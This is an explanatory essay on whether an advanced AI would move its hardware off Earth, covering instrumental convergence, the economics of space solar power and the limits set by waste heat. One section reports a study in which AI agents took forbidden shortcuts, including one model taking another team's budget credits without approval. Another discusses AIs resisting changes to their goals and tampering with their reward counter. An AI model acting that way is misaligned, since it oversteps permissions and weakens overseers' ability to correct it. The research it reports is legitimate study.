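# Whether and why an advanced AI system would move its infrastructure off Earth

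## What it would mean for an AI to move off Earth, and who proposed it

Since the 1970s, some roboticists and astronomers have believed that intelligent machines, once capable enough, would do better in space than on Earth. Most of the Solar System's sunlight and raw material is away from Earth, and machines don't need air or food. On this view, an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would build its computers and factories in space and might eventually have little use for Earth.

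People care whether an advanced AI system would move off Earth mostly because of what it would mean for them, and some find the idea comforting. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, a personal newsletter, shares the common worry about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. But he doubts that such a system would need to exterminate anyone, and asks, "If Earth itself becomes the problem, why stay here?" Others expect it to take what it can use from both Earth and space, and to end human life in the process. The question also matters commercially, because several companies now want to put the computers that run AI into orbit.

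### Expansion, relocation and departure

An AI system's infrastructure is the computers, power supply, factories and communication links it needs to run and maintain itself. The question of moving off Earth is about this hardware, since only the software can travel by radio.

Expansion means adding infrastructure in space while keeping what is on Earth. A company with twenty data centres on the ground that launches a twenty-first has expanded. Strong sunlight above the atmosphere may be a good reason to launch it, but not to switch off the other twenty, which are paid for and still earn money.

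An AI system has relocated once most of its infrastructure is off Earth, which can happen through growth alone. Suppose a system has a thousand data centers on the ground and one in orbit, and the number in orbit doubles every year while the number on the ground stays the same. After ten years it has 1,024 in orbit, so it has relocated without closing any on the ground.

Departure is relocation in which the system, or its owner, also gives up the infrastructure on Earth. In the same example, someone would have to shut a thousand working halls. Better sites elsewhere would not be reason enough to do that unless the halls also cost more to keep than they yielded, or endangered the rest of the system. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares responds to the hope that an AI indifferent to people would leave them alone and mine asteroids instead. He answers that it could harvest both the Sun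 and the living matter on Earth. Whatever one thinks of the rest of his case, this step is sound, because a reason to expand into space is not by itself a reason to leave Earth.

### Who picks the site

"AI moving to space" can refer to two different decisions. In one, a company puts its AI's computers in orbit. An orbital data centre is a satellite, or a group of them, that does large-scale computing on solar power. Goldman (2026) reported in February that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had filed plans with the US communications regulator for what amounts to a million-satellite data-centre network. Musk predicts that AI will be mainly a space business by the beginning of the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). He cites the energy AI needs, the shortage of land for solar panels, the permits, and the lower cost he expects in orbit. These are an owner's reasons, and the AI has no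 say in the decision. If power on the ground became cheap and permits easy to get, the same reasons would favour moving the computers back to Earth.

In the other case, the AI chooses the site itself. To do that, it would need goals that more hardware would help it achieve, and enough control over money, factories or rockets to get the hardware built and launched. How much land prices and permits mattered to such a system would depend on its goals and on how much it still had to deal with people. There are also cases in between. A company may well ask its AI to plan where the next data centres should go, but the company still makes the choice as long as its staff can reject the plan.

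Musk has both forecast cheap orbital computing and expressed a view about the destiny of minds. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he suggested humanity could count spreading superintelligence beyond Earth as a success. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) Satellites that work well and are profitable would support the forecast by showing that computers can run in orbit and at what price. That matters for any AI that might want to go there, but it can't show that an AI would want to.

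### Watts, orbits and rockets

A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A human body uses about 100 watts and a kettle about 2,000. A very large AI data centre uses a gigawatt, or a billion watts, as much as ten million human bodies. Google's Travis Beals estimated that matching one in orbit would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, The Decoder reported.

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. Low Earth orbit extends from a few hundred to about 2,000 km up. At 550 km, gravity is still about 85% as strong as on the ground, and a satellite travels at 7.6 km per second, circling the planet in about 96 minutes.

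Most of the work of getting there goes into speed, not height. Each kilogram in that orbit carries about 29 million joules of energy of motion and only about 5 million from having been lifted. Together these come to some 9.4 kilowatt-hours, or about a dollar's worth of electricity at ten cents a unit. Launching is expensive for another reason, which is that a rocket has to carry its propellant with it and spend propellant on lifting propellant. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out the consequences in 1903:

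Δv = v_e × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed the rocket needs, v_e is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at take-off and m₁ is its mass after the propellant is gone. Reaching low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 km per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km per second, so the rocket must weigh roughly 8.5 times as much at take-off as in orbit. About 12 of every 100 tonnes on the launch pad reach orbit, including the tanks and engines. Gunpowder has an exhaust speed of about 1 km per second, which would raise the ratio to around 12,000. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recounts that Tsiolkovsky concluded, 41 years before any rocket reached space, that liquid fuels would work and gunpowder would not.

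Because the ratio grows exponentially with the speed required, writers who imagine very large machinery in space usually assume that self-replicating factories would build it there instead of anyone launching it from Earth. These factories would make copies of themselves from local materials such as asteroid rock and metal. The largest structure these writers imagine is a Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, in which a very large number of solar collectors orbit a star and capture much of its light. In its essay, Epoch AI complains, with some justification, that people who debate the future of AI constantly invoke Dyson swarms but hardly ever work out how hard one would be to build.

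### From Moravec to the present

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, gave an early and unusually complete version of the idea in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978). He noted that people can stay healthy in space only inside massive machinery that simulates the Earth, while small probes already cruised the Solar System unprotected. The physicist Gerard O'Neill was then promoting large human settlements in space. Moravec expected these settlements to come, but he thought machines would outgrow them, and he described outer space as "prime grazing land for machinery".

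His argument was based on cost. The Apollo programme had spent forty billion dollars to get people to the Moon, while the Viking project had needed only one billion to get machines to Mars. He said that landers with human abilities would have taught us far more in their years on Mars than Apollo taught us about the Moon. He expected the first space industries to be conventional, with people supervising machines that processed bought-in raw materials. Because keeping a person alive in space costs so much, there would be more machinery per person than on Earth from the start, and the ratio would rise as the machines improved. Solar-powered robots in the asteroids would then turn raw material into metals, semiconductors and plastics, and use these to build more robots and plants. If the plants reproduced faster than they wore out, their number would grow exponentially, and an owner who took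 a small fraction of the output could become very rich. Eventually the machines would be cleverer than people and would spread into the universe, "leaving us behind in a figurative cloud of dust".

In Moravec's scenario, machines move off Earth because a business grows, not because an AI decides to leave, and they end up running their own affairs. He did not expect machines to keep clear of people on Earth, and he considered them a threat because they would be "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". His dates have held up poorly. He expected truly smart machines by 2010, and nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself.

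The essay appeared in 1982 in the second volume of *The Endless Frontier*, and Moravec continued to hold its conclusion. He said in a 1992 speech, archived by Elon University, that as machines grew smarter, "space will be theirs". *The Age of Robots* describes robots that would advance from the level of reptiles to that of mammals, then primates, then people. In the same period, Moravec proposed banishing enhanced minds from Earth.

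Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose neural networks powered much of the speech recognition and translation of the 2010s, argued that AIs would move into space for its resources. In a 2016 talk, he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. The following June, he told a United Nations summit that AIs would realise what people realised long ago, that most resources lie outside the "thin film of biosphere" (TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, 2017). He made his fullest case that year in Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, where he wrote that space is hostile to people but friendly to suitably designed robots, and that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

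In Moravec's account, machines spread because it is profitable, while in Schmidhuber's they spread because they set their own goals. Schmidhuber was extrapolating from his own research on "artificial curiosity", in which programs invent new problems and earn rewards for solving them. Going from such programs to AIs that seek out asteroids is a large extrapolation, and he qualified it himself. He thought some AIs would remain fascinated with life, at least until they fully understood it. He also expected a great variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals, which makes it hard to say what AI in general would do. His estimate of the time needed to fill the galaxy fell from a few million years in 2016 to a few hundred thousand in 2017, so his numbers are best read as illustrations.

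Martin Rees, for many years Britain's Astronomer Royal, came to the subject through the search for extraterrestrial life. In *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015), he called the Earth's biosphere "far from optimal" for advanced AI and expected robotic builders to have the most scope in space, where weightlessness allows huge and very thin structures. In *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, he conjectures that any intelligence astronomers might detect will not be biological, will not have stayed on the planet where its biological makers lived, and will have intentions that people cannot fathom. He also told an audience at the University of Cambridge that such minds probably float freely in space.

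The third conjecture is hard to reconcile with the second, because predicting where a mind will live partly means predicting what it wants. The physical reasoning also has a gap. A machine that can do without gravity and air doesn't need a planet, but it wouldn't necessarily avoid one, and Rees's Nautilus essay allows for minds that live contemplative lives deep under a planetary ocean. He also thought that machine minds need not be expansionist, in which case the abundance of resources in space would give them no reason to go there.

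Other writers on alien civilisations have proposed different destinations. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggested in 2005 that advanced civilisations would move their computing to the cold outskirts of the galaxy, because computers can process information more efficiently at low temperatures. This is a reason to move away from stars, whereas the sunlight Schmidhuber cites is a reason to stay near one. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019) places the machines at Lagrangian points, where a craft can hold its position relative to two larger bodies such as the Earth and the Moon.

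The newest scholarly version is Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), which addresses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if they are common. Tomaswick (2026), in *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, sums up the idea as aliens outsourcing cosmic exploration to AI. Ivliev uses "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" to mean the threshold at which a civilisation can sustain industry that extends itself. He expects the expansion that follows to be spread out, quiet and run through machines, but also partly biological. In this version the civilisation expands along with its machines, which don't have to leave anyone behind.

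### The argument in five premises

The following argument that an AI would relocate combines points from these sources. Saying that an AI "wants" something means only that it acts to get it, regardless of what, if anything, goes on in its mind.

1. The AI wants more energy and matter than it has.
2. Space has more of them than Earth.
3. Machines can use them there.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of distance and transport.
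5. Nothing else ties the AI to Earth.

The conclusion that an AI would leave Earth depends on all five premises. An AI that wants more resources might not leave Earth to get them. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) proposes that people could give a resource-hungry AI the Earth's interior, which offers metals, geothermal energy and shelter from radiation, and which people hardly use. The paper concedes that early digging might conflict with human infrastructure and that the machines would need efficient cooling. Even so, an AI could accept premises 1 to 3 and dig if it found the first few thousand kilometres of rock easier to reach than the asteroids. Someone who gives each premise an 80% probability, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion a probability of about 33%.

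Moravec argued mainly for premises 3 and 4, and Schmidhuber for 1 and 2. Premise 5 has received the least attention, and how strong it must be depends on the conclusion. Expansion does not require it. Relocation requires that no tie be strong enough to keep most of the infrastructure on Earth. Departure requires that there be no ties at all, since any tie would be a reason to keep something running on Earth. Possible ties include a chip factory that would be hard to replace, customers, ore still worth digging, curiosity about living things, and a wish to keep watch on people who might build a rival.

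## Why an AI might want more energy and matter than it has

The first premise is that an AI wants more energy and matter than it has. The usual argument is that this desire follows from whatever else the AI wants, so no designer would have to build it in. Similarly, nearly all people have a use for money, even though their plans differ.

### Resources as a means

The standard illustration is a chess robot that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) describes in *Rational agents have universal drives*. Its only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computers would help it play better, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it tries to get both, although nobody told it to. It prefers to get them early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them. It also has a reason to explore space, since "most resources are ultimately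 in space".

In a 2008 lecture, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work). The argument goes back to his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". So he allowed from the start that a careful designer might build a chess robot that doesn't seek more resources.

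In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom also thinks that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so we shouldn't assume that a highly intelligent machine would give up material wealth the way a wise person might.

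Bostrom thinks an AI would have uses for more hardware than it needs to run its own mind, even if it had no one to impress. It could think faster and for longer, create more lives, real or simulated, keep backups and build defences. He thinks such projects "could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources". He also expects those resources to become easier to obtain. Once someone can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself from the materials it finds, they only have to build the first one.

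He concedes that expansion may be a poor investment for an agent without such technology, and that equally powerful rivals may have already taken everything within an agent's reach. The first premise therefore depends partly on the fourth, about cost, because how much more energy and matter an AI will seek depends on the cost of getting them.

### How patient the AI has to be

The argument holds only if the AI has a goal that can always be served a little better, cares about results far in the future nearly as much as immediate ones, and plans far enough ahead to spend resources on something that yields nothing for years.

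A small calculation shows how patient it must be. Suppose a system can build a second site, as productive as its first, by giving up a tenth of its output for ten years. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit of output next year compared with one this year, so that δ = 0.9 means it counts next year's output at 90%, the year after's at 81%, and so on. Building costs it

0.1 × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ⁹)

and brings in

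δ¹⁰ + δ¹¹ + δ¹² + …

The gain exceeds the cost when δ¹⁰ is greater than 1/11, or δ is above about 0.79, so a system with a δ of 0.9 builds the site and one with a δ of 0.7 does not.

Bostrom correctly notes that steady discounting would never halt expansion, because it reduces the weight of the resources spent on a distant future probe as much as the weight of the gain. For the same reason, a system that discounts too steeply to build the first site will turn down every later one on the same terms. A deadline can also rule out building. Even with no discounting, the system in the example breaks even only after eleven years, so if its task ends in ten, it would spend resources on a site and get no use from it.

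### Three goals and a second planet

Suppose a mathematician tells a system to prove one theorem. If its computers on Earth find the proof in a month, it has no use for a second planet's worth of power that takes decades to collect. It might still want more if there is no proof it can find, because its search would never end. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a system working on a famous conjecture about prime numbers might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

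The system may also find the proof and keep checking it. Bostrom describes an agent that wants 32 paperclips, has made them, and keeps acquiring resources to test whether there are really 32. He says it would do this only if the extra tests sacrificed nothing it cared about and it had nothing better to do. A small penalty would break that condition. If the chance of an error in the proof is one in a million, all the hardware in the galaxy can raise the system's chance of success by at most one in a million. A designer could outweigh that gain by penalizing building on another planet by two millionths of the value of success.

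By contrast, a chess robot that wants as many wins as possible always gains from more resources. Twice the power lets it play twice as many games, and a third planet adds as many wins as the second did. If its δ is above 0.79, it keeps building. A trading system whose owners want as much money as possible has the same kind of goal. The wording of the goal still matters, because Omohundro's robot has to beat good players, and if only people count as good players, there are none on the second planet.

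The third system is an assistant whose goal is to look after the health of one country's people, in ways they approve of. The clinics, medicines and food all have to be on Earth, and a power station elsewhere wouldn't directly help provide them. But Bostrom says that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would want resources from beyond it, to compute better plans for the planet and to defend it. Each addition helps less than the last, though. Suppose the assistant's current plans fail to prevent a tenth of avoidable illness, and each doubling of its computing power halves what remains. The first doubling removes five percentage points, and the tenth removes about a hundredth of a point. At that stage a second planet is worth having only if it costs almost nothing, as Bostrom thinks it would, and only if the country's people don't mind. They might prefer to spend the money on hospitals.

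Of these systems, only the chess robot would pay a substantial price for the second planet.

### Useful things that nobody pursues

An agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the milk.

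David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about scruples. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Thorstad writes about power, but the debate covers energy and matter too, since Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts resources among the ways of increasing an agent's power. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to many agents from the claims that they would pursue it and that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity for good. He finds that the leading arguments fail to establish the last of these. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar idea, that AIs may want power but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

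Expansion into space requires much less than that. Thorstad's objection is weaker here than against forecasts of catastrophe, because the scruple that stops him from robbing a bank might not stop a machine from mining an uninhabited asteroid. Gallow's objection is stronger here than Thorstad's, because an asteroid, like a billion dollars, takes a great deal of time and effort to get.

### What follows from unknown goals

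Gallow also put the thesis into mathematical form. He asks what a perfectly rational superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would choose if we knew nothing about its desires. A function D gives every way the world could go, W, a number for how well it would satisfy Sia. The expected utility of an act A is then

Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

summed over all worlds, where P_A(W) is the probability of W on the supposition that Sia does A. Gallow draws the values of D at random. Every world has the same average value, values above and below the average are equally likely, and the value of one world carries no information about the value of another. He proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. "Get more resources" has no advantage over "leave them alone".

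Sia does have some tendencies in other cases. If it has three or more options, and the values of D follow a bell curve, it is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. When it makes a series of decisions, it also tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. In one example, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With ten prizes, each equally likely to be its favourite, it waits nine times in ten. But a tendency to keep more choices open is not a desire for resources, or even for survival. Gallow shows that this tendency can lead Sia to play Russian roulette, if each round it survives brings another choice and the safe option ends the game.

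One reply is that the one-off decisions are irrelevant, because the reason to gather resources is to be better placed for later decisions. The random desires seem to me the bigger weakness.

If Sia is no more likely to prefer a world with two million chess wins than a world with one million, then it would prefer more wins only by chance, and it has no consistent reason to want a second planet. Ordinary goals have more structure than that. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else, but he sets this aside for the sake of argument. His result defeats the claim that intelligence alone leads an AI to seek resources, whatever its goals, but it has little bearing on a robot that we know wants to win at chess.

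### Whether an AI could settle for contentment

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thinks a superintelligence might simply choose to want less. He set out the idea in *My thoughts on AI safety* (2025), and Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes the central passage. Economists often assume local nonsatiation, which means that whatever an agent has, some small change would please it more. Smith says this fails for an AI that can rewrite its utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes. Such an AI could put itself at a "bliss point" and would then have no use for infinite water, energy or land. He sees people already heading that way, because in rich societies the consumption of goods has levelled off and spending has shifted to services. (Levelling off is some way short of bliss, since those societies go on consuming goods every year.)

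The usual reason given for why an AI wouldn't rewrite itself to be content is that it would judge the change by its current goals. A chess robot could foresee that a contented version of itself would win no more games, a terrible result by its current standard. Omohundro gives the example of a system that loves books and would guard against any change that made it burn them. Bostrom considers preserving one's final goals, in a sense, even more fundamental than survival.

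Gallow's model gives this reply some support. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. It will change them only if it prefers changing and getting *a* to keeping them and getting either prize. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one Sia most prefers, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

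There are exceptions, and one of them supports Smith's view. Omohundro observes that if a chess robot's goal is to maximize the number in its internal win counter, it can raise the number without playing, and would do so if it could. Even then, the robot might still have a use for more matter, because each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number a counter can hold. Changing its own score would end an AI's demand for resources only if the score had a maximum and the AI was confident that nobody would lower it later.

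Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author question the reply itself in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. If they are right, Smith's rewrite is rationally permissible, but that doesn't make it likely. A system that forecasts the results of each action and scores them by its current goal will still give the rewrite a low score. Smith also proposes that designers give fairly smart AIs the power to change their goals, and his idea is more convincing as advice to designers than as a prediction of what an AI would do unprompted.

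Martin Rees argues that machine minds need not be expansionist, because Darwinian selection favoured aggression as well as intelligence, whereas later minds will be designed. But Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on inherited aggression, since a machine that calculates digits of pi could expand without any hostility. Selection could also favour expansion among designed systems. If 999 systems never expand, and one that starts the same size as each of them doubles its infrastructure every year, after ten years it will have more than all the others combined, unless they or their owners stop it. An expansionist system could therefore hold most of the hardware even if nearly all systems were as peaceable as Rees imagines.

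### What trained agents have done

Researchers have begun to look for this behaviour in real systems. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten AI models seven office-like jobs at a computer terminal. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. In one job, the model had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget and could take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, it had to submit a training run before a deadline and could use someone else's account with a higher quota. Each model attempted all eight versions of each job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

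The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the count from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. In the versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the task, which fits the idea that they took it as a means of completing the task.

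In one pair of runs of the budget job, the official route was blocked and the team was 500 credits short. The model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from the other team without permission, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 took exactly what the task needed, which is closer to the system with one theorem to prove than to the chess robot, though a single run is weak evidence.

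Results in this field also depend heavily on the set-up. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, Hopman and colleagues found low rates of resource acquisition and other tested behaviors in realistic scenarios in March 2026, but these rates were highly sensitive to prompt wording that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative. In PropensityBench, a set of simulated high-stakes scenarios from November 2025, models under pressure frequently chose dangerous tools.

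These experiments were far removed from any decision about asteroids. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* had short tasks, took their goals from a prompt and worked in sandboxes where their actions had no lasting consequences. The researchers recorded only what the agents did, so they couldn't tell whether a long-term goal lay behind it, and they found no sign of coherent planning against the users. To test the premise directly, researchers could give an agent a task it can finish, leave more money and computing power within its reach, and check whether it keeps acquiring them after the task is done. The budget and quota jobs couldn't test that, because in both the extra resources were a way to finish the task.

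## Sunlight in space and the heat limit on Earth

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would find nearly all of it away from Earth, because the Sun shines in every direction and only a tiny fraction of its light reaches Earth. According to the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*, the Sun gives off about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts 1.75 × 10¹⁷.

The ratio comes from geometry. By the time sunlight reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius. The share it catches is

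πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

with R at 6,370 km and d at about 150 million km. That is one part in 2.2 billion.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts on average. Earth receives about 9,200 times as much power from the Sun as people use, and the Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times human use. An AI could get ten times today's human energy use on Earth, but not a million times.

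### The same panel in orbit and on the ground

Above the atmosphere, a solar panel facing the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre. Night and slanting sunlight alone cut the average at Earth's surface to 340 watts, because the surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the light. Air and cloud reduce it further. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, the physicist Damon Binder uses 200 watts as the round-the-clock average for a sunny site, so a panel in constant sunlight gets 6.8 times as much. In Britain, where the average is nearer 110 watts, the ratio is about 12. A computer that runs all year also needs power in winter, and London gets roughly a tenth as much sunlight in December as in June.

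A satellite at 550 km can spend up to 36 minutes of each 96-minute orbit in Earth's shadow, which reduces its advantage over the sunny site to a factor of about four. To stay in sunlight nearly all the time, it has to orbit along the line between day and night.

Comparing whole systems gives a similar ratio. Binder's panel turns a quarter of the light into electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves an average of 40 watts per square metre. If half of the steady supply passes through his iron-air batteries, which return 55% of the energy put in, about 28 watts remain. A megawatt of steady power then needs some 35,000 square metres of panels, or five football pitches. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that a megawatt of computing in a sunny orbit needs 5,640 square metres, about a sixth as much. He warns that feasibility also depends on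 whether the satellite can shed its heat, exchange data with the ground and last long enough to be worth launching.

Six solar panels on the ground can match the output of one in orbit. Orbit is the better choice only if putting a panel there adds less to the cost than five more ground panels and the land and batteries they need.

Land for solar panels would eventually run out. Binder calculates that panels on all the world's land would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, some 320 times what people use now. They would need 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, while known resources are 1.5 billion, and would leave no land for growing food. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give a higher estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, where they write that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000 times, and that solar power in space could raise it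 roughly a billion times more. Their figure for Earth would require a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so many panels would have to float on the sea.

### How waste heat warms the planet

An AI that stayed on Earth would also have to manage its waste heat. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and almost everything else that uses energy eventually turns it into heat too. Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

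Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight it intercepts and absorbs the rest, which comes to 238 watts for each square metre of its surface. Its temperature settles at the point where it radiates as much as it takes in. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add waste heat, Q, to this balance:

238 + Q = τσT⁴

T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and τ allows for the greenhouse effect, which keeps some of the surface's radiation from escaping. Dividing by the same equation without waste heat removes σ and τ:

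T / T₀ = (1 + Q/238)^¼

T₀ is today's average temperature of 288 K, or 15 °C. For small values of x, the fourth root of 1 + x is about 1 + x/4, so the percentage rise in temperature is about a quarter of the percentage rise in radiated power. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise the temperature by 0.25%, or about 0.7 K. One percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts is more, 3.4 watts per square metre, and that much waste heat would warm the planet by about 1.0 K. Today's waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre and accounts for about a hundredth of a degree of warming.

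These warming estimates are probably too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against climate simulations for the United States and western Europe, where future waste heat might reach 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gave 0.36 K of warming, while the simulations gave between 0.44 and 0.54 K.

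Waste heat at the 1% level, 3.4 watts per square metre, would roughly double the human effect on the planet's energy balance. The IGCC, a yearly update of climate indicators, estimates that effect at 3.10 watts per square metre in 2025, mostly from greenhouse gases. Clean energy sources would not prevent the added warming.

### When the limit would be reached

Human energy use would have to grow to 92 times today's level for its waste heat to equal 1% of the sunlight Earth intercepts. That would take about 270 years at 2025's growth rate of 1.7%, or about 150 years at 3%.

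Machines that build machines could get there much sooner, since a factor of 92 is less than seven doublings. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. Binder's series reaches the same result, even under heavy regulation, according to Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*. The two estimates are hardly independent, because both rely on the same kind of tables. For energy alone, Binder thinks cheap, short-lived solar equipment could double in ten days to a month. That would require abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and he acknowledges that complex products such as chips and robots might slow the economy's growth.

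The table shows how far away some higher levels of waste heat are. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 K could collapse global biodiversity. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) treats waste heat as having the same effect as extra sunlight. It reports that in climate models, a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans boil away, would begin when sunlight increased by somewhere between 10% and 21%.

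| Level of waste heat | Times today's energy use | Doublings | Years at 1.7% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of intercepted sunlight | 92 | 6.5 | 270 | 150 |
| 6 K of warming by the simple formula | 550 | 9.1 | 370 | 210 |
| Runaway greenhouse, low estimate | 640 | 9.3 | 380 | 220 |
| Runaway greenhouse, high estimate | 1,340 | 10.4 | 430 | 240 |

The low estimate for a runaway greenhouse corresponds to only 7 K of warming under the simple formula, which is a good reason to use the formula only for the first few degrees.

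Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) give a much shorter forecast in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. They calculate that if energy use grew 15% a year, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that stands to gain if industry moves into space. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper, objects that 67 years is an upper bound, because Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula also leaves out the greenhouse effect, which makes the limit look further away than it is.

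But Nachtrieb and Smith's forecast of 67 years depends on the whole world's energy use growing as fast as AI's electricity use. O'Callaghan (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. That is an average of 47 billion watts, about 1/400 of human energy use. Starting from that lower figure adds 40 years to the forecast. If their electricity use grew by 15% a year, data centres alone would reach the 1% level in about 75 years.

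Steady growth over such periods is a bold assumption. In the 1960s the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that, at the growth rates of the time, the heat people produced would rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. That implies growth of roughly 5% a year, but Nachtrieb and Smith give the actual average from 1964 to 2024 as 2.1%. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) compares six decades of energy data with the steady 1% growth curve that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev used in 1964, and finds that the two diverge substantially.

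Abbot and Malani explain why growth in energy use might slow or stop. Between 1965 and 2020, income per person grew by 1.73% a year and population by 1.54%, while the energy needed for each dollar of output fell by about 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew by 2.07% a year. If population had stayed constant, energy use would have grown by only 0.53% a year, and they estimate that it would then take 1,500 to 2,000 years to reach the limit. If income per person also grew no faster than efficiency, energy use would never reach the limit.

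Falling birth rates would not slow down an AI that built its own machines, but it could become more efficient. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current kinds of chip could do about 200 times as many calculations per joule as they do now, and that the improvement could be about a millionfold before chips reached the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. With a millionfold improvement, the AI could do a million times as much computing without producing more heat. A chess robot built to win as many games as possible would use the better chips and then look for more energy to run them, so efficiency would delay its need for other sites but not remove it.

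### Why the limit is stricter for nuclear power

How much an energy source warms the planet depends on where its energy would otherwise have gone. The energy in uranium or fusion fuel would have stayed in the fuel, so all the heat from a reactor is extra heat for the planet. A fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each watt it supplies to a computer adds about three watts of heat, including the watt the computer gives off. Most designs for fusion plants also use heat to drive turbines, so they would have a similar problem.

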